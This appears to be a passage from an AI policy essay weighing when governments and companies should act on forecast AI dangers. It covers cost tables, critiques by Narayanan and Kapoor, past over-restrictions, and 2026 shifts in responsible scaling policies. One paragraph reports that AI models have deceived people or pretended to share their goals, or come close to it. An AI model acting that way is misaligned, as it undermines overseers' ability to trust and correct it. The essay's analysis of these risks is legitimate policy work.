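| $30 billion, because victims recover most of their losses | Prepare | Wait | Wait |
| $100 billion | Act now | Prepare | Wait |
| $1,000 billion, because the harm is permanent | Act now | Act now | Act now |

These results depend on early safeguards addressing the right danger. Suppose they have only a 50% chance of doing so, although the government can still respond to a warning if they fail. With $100 billion at stake and a 50% chance of warning, acting now then costs $15.5 billion on average, which is more than waiting. Acting now costs more as long as there is any chance of a warning. Unpredictability makes a timely warning less likely, which favours acting early, but it also makes early safeguards more likely to address the wrong danger.

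The chance that a warning comes in time also depends on how long a safeguard takes to put in place. Governments should therefore act earliest on slow measures, such as new laws, and can wait before taking quick ones, such as restricting access to a model.

The table also supports Casper and colleagues' case for rules that produce evidence. If reporting rules raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 70%, a government that planned to wait would save $3.6 billion on average. The rules would be worth having if they cost less than that.

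Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject.

A government can partly avoid the first problem by asking which probabilities would change its choice. With a 50% chance of warning and $100 billion of damage, preparing is better than waiting if the danger has more than an 8% chance of arriving, and acting now is best above about 27%. People who estimate that chance at 10% and 25% can therefore agree to prepare, but the calculation won't settle a disagreement between people who estimate it at 2% and 50%.

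### When a forecast is a reason for restraint

A company that expects a danger and goes ahead has chosen to take the risk and can't plead ignorance, so good forecasts don't necessarily favour carrying on, even though they help a company prepare. Amodei's call to slow down relied on dangers he said he could foresee. In *Cyber attacks?*, a response to his essay, Blanchette and Vaast want companies to use the extra time to work out how unlikely but serious failures could happen.

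But if companies are blamed for dangers they foresaw, they have a reason not to look for dangers or write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw can hurt the company in a later lawsuit. A regulator can weaken this incentive by requiring every large developer to record its forecasts.

People may not stop even when they reach a danger they foresaw. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise, written in 2020, to pause development if AI appeared to deceive people or pretend to share their goals. Models have since done this or come close, and the essay argues that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. That threshold may have been too low, since those behaviours haven't yet caused a catastrophe, but a company could say the same of every later threshold.

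### When the feared ability doesn't arrive

A forecast can also be wrong because the danger never comes or is milder than predicted. For example, a government that had relied only on AI's unexpectedly early success on the virology test might have overestimated the danger, since the trial of practical laboratory work led most forecasters to lower their estimates slightly.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives examples of restrictions that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later lifted the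 restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

These cases show that early restrictions can block valuable uses, but they may also make caution look worse than it is, because a restriction that prevents a disaster can look unnecessary. The fact that AI systems lack an ability today is also weak evidence that they won't gain it later. One compromise is to give an early rule an expiry date, so that lawmakers must re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

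### How these positions moved in 2026

Karnofsky changed his position on company promises the most. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, he explains that he had wanted the original policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this didn't require unbreakable promises because companies would be embarrassed to fall short. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers that companies set goals instead.

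In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of the change wrote that political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than hoped. Critics replied that Anthropic had abandoned the central idea of pausing when a model became too dangerous. Some had understood the pause as a firm promise and relied on it.

Anderljung had already moved towards adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), co-written with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. The paper argues that controlling which systems companies build, and how these spread, becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. GovAI, Anderljung's institute at the time of both papers, reviewed Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). It judged honesty about constraints better than promises a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken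 their own policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor still put resilience first, but they now give more attention to the possibility of a sudden break. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) had already explained that "normal" didn't mean predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement interrupts it. Their essay on government intervention accepts that testing before release could give defenders time, though it estimates that restricting access gains a few months at most.

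In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded the research organisation STABL with Bommasani, who had called for better evidence in a 2024 article. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central". They also plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research, to give early warning of recursive self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

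Toner's buffer, the time before open-weight models catch up with leading models, has become shorter, at least for hacking. Microsoft, which also wants defenders to use that time, argued in December 2026 that unpredictability makes it more important to have adaptable rules in place before a severe crisis.
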